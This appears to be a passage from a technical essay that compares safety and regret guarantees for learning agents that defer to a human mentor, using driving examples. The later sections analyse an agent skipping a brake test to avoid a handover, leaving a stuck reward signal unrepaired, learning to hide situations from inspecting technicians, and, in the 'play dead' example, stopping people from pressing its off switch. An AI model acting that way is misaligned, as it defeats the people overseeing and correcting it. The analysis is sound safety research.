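Suppose a human driver would earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. At step 1 the agent hits a kerb and bends the axle. It still earns 0.9 for that step, but from then on nobody can earn more than 0.4 per step in this car. The agent then drives exactly as the human would.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent's value at step 1 is $0.01\times0.9 + 0.99\times0.4 = 0.405$, which is 0.495 less than the human's. From step 2 onwards the shortfall is zero, because a human who took over would have the same bent axle. The sum of squared shortfalls, which the Golden Handcuffs theorem limits, is therefore 0.245 however long the run. Measured against a human who has a separate run from the start, the agent's regret is about 5,000 after 10,000 steps and about 500,000 after a million, so its average loss stays at about 0.5 per step.

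The Golden Handcuffs schedule leaves the first move to the agent. The formula for rollout length contains $\ln t$, which is zero at step 1, so the first rollout has length zero. Only the safety check can put the mentor in control at that step.

Kosoy's measure makes one comparison, at the start of the run, and discounts later rewards. With the human's 0.9 as the comparator, it is 0.495 here and approaches 0.5 as the horizon grows. A theorem proving that this measure goes to zero therefore rules out such damage. Golden Handcuffs sums one comparison per step, so no single step adds much to the total, even one that ruins the rest of the run.

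Kosoy also describes a comparator for runs divided into episodes, which starts each new episode from the state the agent has reached. With episodes of 100 steps, the bent axle causes a loss of 49.5 relative to the comparator in the first episode and none afterwards. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

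Gradual damage is even harder to detect from the present. Suppose that once every 10,000 steps the agent does something that permanently lowers all later rewards by 1%, and the human never does. After 459 such acts, or 4.6 million steps, the agent earns less than a hundredth of its initial reward per step. If the human would have earned 1 at every step, the regret from the start is about 3.6 million. The sum of squared shortfalls is about 0.25, because each act creates a shortfall only in the few hundred steps leading to it, and that shortfall is at most 1% of the reward still available.

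A comparator that starts from the present can also be more demanding than one that starts from the beginning. For example, a cautious human might stay behind a lorry forever, earning 0.5 per step, but would earn 1 per step on the open road. If the agent overtakes safely and then drives slowly, earning 0.7 per step, it beats the human's run from the start by 0.2 per step but falls 0.3 short of what the human would earn by taking over now. Golden Handcuffs has to make good use of whatever position it reaches, even if the human would never have reached it.

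Because traps rule out regret bounds in general environments, the guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agent and its relatives compare performance from the present onward. Comparing performance from the start requires stronger assumptions. Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to bound regret on reward where traps exist, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, both from 2019. Both assume finitely many states, so an agent that runs long enough could ask about every state. Kosoy's formula contains the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states, so Plaut and colleagues are wrong to say that both bounds grow in proportion to the number of states.

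Golden Handcuffs relies on a separate safety theorem for protection against early damage. But if no short program can recognize the harmful action, neither that theorem nor the performance guarantee rules out the agent taking it once.

### How people take over

In all six models, the mentor's action takes effect on the same step as the request, but people take longer to respond. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies in which drivers had to take control from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. These times do not measure how well people drove once they had control.

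If a driver needs 2.7 seconds to take over a car travelling at 108 km/h, the car covers 81 metres in that time. At ten decisions per second, that is 27 decisions for which the theorems assume a human is driving, although the human has not yet taken over. A Golden Handcuffs safety deferral lasts for one decision, after which the agent checks the expected value again. If that value has risen above −1, the agent takes back control before the human has touched the wheel.

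The slow start also matters for the comparator. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 27 steps carry 24% of the discounted weight, so a human who earns nothing during those steps and 1 per step afterwards has a value of 0.76, not 1. Ebtekar and Cohen's definitions cannot represent such a person, because the mentor's policy depends only on past actions, observations and rewards, and the history doesn't record who chose each action. Mentee's history does record this, so Cohen and colleagues could include a mentor who drives badly just after taking over. Golden Handcuffs could record it too and compare the agent with a human who has just taken over, but this would lower the standard the agent has to meet.

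A warning would help more. Ebtekar and Cohen limit how often the agent can expect its safety check to trigger a given number of steps later, and this limit suggests a rule that they do not propose. The agent could call the human whenever it thinks the check is at least 50% likely to trigger in 27 steps' time. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a true environment of prior weight $2^{-100}$, the expected number of such warnings is at most

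$$2\times1{,}000\times(27+100)\times69.3 \approx 17.6\text{ million},$$

compared with a limit of 6.9 million for the deferrals themselves. So 2.7 seconds of notice need not raise the limit enormously. But the warning works only for dangers that the agent can see coming. A child running into the road gives the agent no more notice than the human.

The scheduled rollouts require even more from the human. Near step one million, a new rollout starts about every 33 seconds. Not counting safety deferrals, the human takes over about 3,500 times in the first 28 hours. After three years of continuous driving, the car still hands over control every two and a quarter minutes, so the human can hardly do anything else.

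If the agent very rarely asks for help, the human mentor gets less practice at taking over and has less reason to pay attention. Studies of drivers suggest that both make people slower to take over. The learning agents are all supposed to ask less often over time, but the theorems assume that this doesn't affect the mentor's skill. Evidence from the first thousand handovers, when the mentor was alert and in practice, may therefore overstate how well the same person will perform years later.

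### Situations the human would not have created

A human who takes over must also start from the situation the agent's actions have produced. Kosoy requires the advisor to avoid traps in every state, not just those the advisor would normally reach. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the agent takes an action only if the advisor might take it too. As long as the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis, it can reach only situations that the advisor could have reached alone.

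However, the agent may reach them far more often than the advisor does. Suppose the advisor drives past a service station without refueling 10% of the time, whatever the fuel gauge shows. The chance that the advisor passes 20 in a row without refueling is $10^{-20}$, but an agent that learns that skipping them saves time may do so on every trip. The advisor then has to deal with a nearly empty tank in a remote place, a situation the advisor could have created but never has.

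The reward theorem of Plaut and colleagues does not require the mentor to handle such situations well. Their proof already allows for the loss of all later reward once a mistake separates the agent's run from the mentor's, so the theorem holds whether or not the mentor could have rescued the agent. But their guarantee about catastrophes is weak if the mentor is dangerous in the situations the agent reaches.

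In Golden Handcuffs, a human who copes badly with situations inherited from the agent can undermine the safety guarantee itself by being the first to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a driver never crashes when driving alone, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing each time the agent hands over in an awkward place. Over 3,500 such handovers, the chance of at least one crash is about 30%. Ebtekar and Cohen call for research into how feasible it is for mentors to avoid every bad event under these conditions.

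### Reward as a measure of what people want

The guarantees for agents that pursue reward measure performance only by the reward the agent observes. Suppose a delivery car's reward measures how quickly it completes its round, and nothing records how closely it passes cyclists. If the human earns 0.7 while giving cyclists plenty of room and the agent earns 0.8 by squeezing past them, the agent's shortfall is zero, although the owners would much rather have the human driving.

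The safety theorem may not help here either. A busy mentor may squeeze past cyclists often enough to use up the occurrences that $L$ covers, and the agent can then do the same regularly.

Tampering with the reward signal causes a further problem. Suppose a fault leaves the signal stuck at 1. A mentor who repairs it will go back to earning 0.7, so an agent that leaves the fault alone outperforms its mentor by observed reward. The fault also weakens the Golden Handcuffs deferral rule, which relies on expected reward, because poor driving on familiar roads no longer lowers the reward the agent expects. The agent will still hand over to the mentor in a sufficiently novel situation.

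The distance agent avoids this problem because it never uses reward to choose its actions. The regret bound of Plaut and colleagues holds for every reward function that gives each state and action a number between 0 and 1. If what people really want takes this form, the bound covers it, even if nobody can write it down. In the delivery example, the agent would give cyclists about as much room as the human does and take about as long to finish the round. An agent can deliberately outperform its mentor only if it has some measure of success, which its designers then have to trust.

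### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what the human wants, so that it has a reason to let the human decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple case in which a robot considers an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

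A human who makes no mistakes allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of $\max(U,0)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might help and might harm. For example, suppose $U$ is 1 with probability 80% and −2 with probability 20%. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, while waiting is worth 0.8.

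The result can fail if the human makes mistakes. Let $p(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. Waiting is now worth $\mathbb{E}[p(U)\,U]$. If acting at once has a positive expected value, the robot prefers to wait only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p(U))\,U\big] < 0,$$

which means that stopping the robot must prevent more harm than it prevents good.

In the example, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth $0.8 - 1.2q$, so the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 1, acting at once is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth $0.99 - 1.01q$, so the human's error rate has to be below 2%. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. A robot that is certain of a positive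 $U$ gains nothing by waiting, even if the human is never wrong.

A robot that is confident for bad reasons is therefore the least likely to wait. The deferring agents instead follow a deferral rule that their designers program, whether or not the agents' own calculations favor deferring.

In the off-switch game, the human has to judge the robot's proposal, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen require their mentors only to know a safe action. For example, a driver can know to pull over without understanding what the car was planning.

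### Whether the agent has reason to prevent or provoke a handover

An agent programmed to defer under a rule can still avoid deferring, because its earlier actions affect whether the rule applies. Suppose a car hands over to a human when its expected value falls below 0.5, and takes these handovers into account when it plans. Its brakes are faulty with probability 10%, and it can test them without the test itself reducing its reward. The car's own driving is worth 0.9 with good brakes and 0.3 with faulty ones, so driving on without a test is worth 0.84. If the test finds a fault, the human takes over and stops for repairs, which is worth 0.2. Testing is then worth $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.2 = 0.83$, so the car skips the test.

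The same car may also cause a handover. Suppose its own best plan is worth 0.55, just above the threshold, while the human would achieve 0.6. If the car turns into a muddy field where its own driving is worth only 0.45, the human has to take over. If the human can still achieve 0.6 from there, the car raises the expected reward from 0.55 to 0.6 by making its own prospects worse.

Golden Handcuffs removes both motives by having the agent plan as if it will never hand over control. Testing the brakes is then worth $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.3 = 0.84$, the same as not testing, and it is worth more if the result would help the car drive better. The muddy field is worth 0.45, so the car stays on the road. Mentee and the pessimistic agent also choose their own plans as if they will keep control.

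The elementary rule makes the opposite assumption, that the human will take over at the next step. An agent using it may enter a bend too fast because it expects the human to brake immediately, and a human who needs 2.7 seconds to take over will be too late. An agent that expects no help has no reason to take such a risk.

An agent that ignores possible handovers when it plans has no direct motive to influence them, but it can still have indirect ones. In Ebtekar and Cohen's "play dead" example, an AI that plans as if nobody will press its off switch still has reason to stop people from pressing it.

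Golden Handcuffs has an internal trigger instead of a switch, but what people do after a handover is still part of the environment. Suppose technicians inspect the car for an hour after every safety deferral, and it earns no reward during the inspection. At ten decisions per second, an hour is 36,000 steps, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the inspection removes almost all of the agent's discounted future reward. The agent can learn that certain situations lead to inspections without representing the handover itself. It may respond by staying on familiar roads, which is what its designers want, but it may also learn to hide those situations from the technicians.

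The safety theorem could stop the agent from being the first to interfere with an inspection. But if a mentor has ever unplugged a sensor to clean it, the designers need a larger $L$ that also covers repetitions, or a program that distinguishes cleaning a sensor from hiding something. Such a program may be much longer than one that only detects an unplugged sensor.
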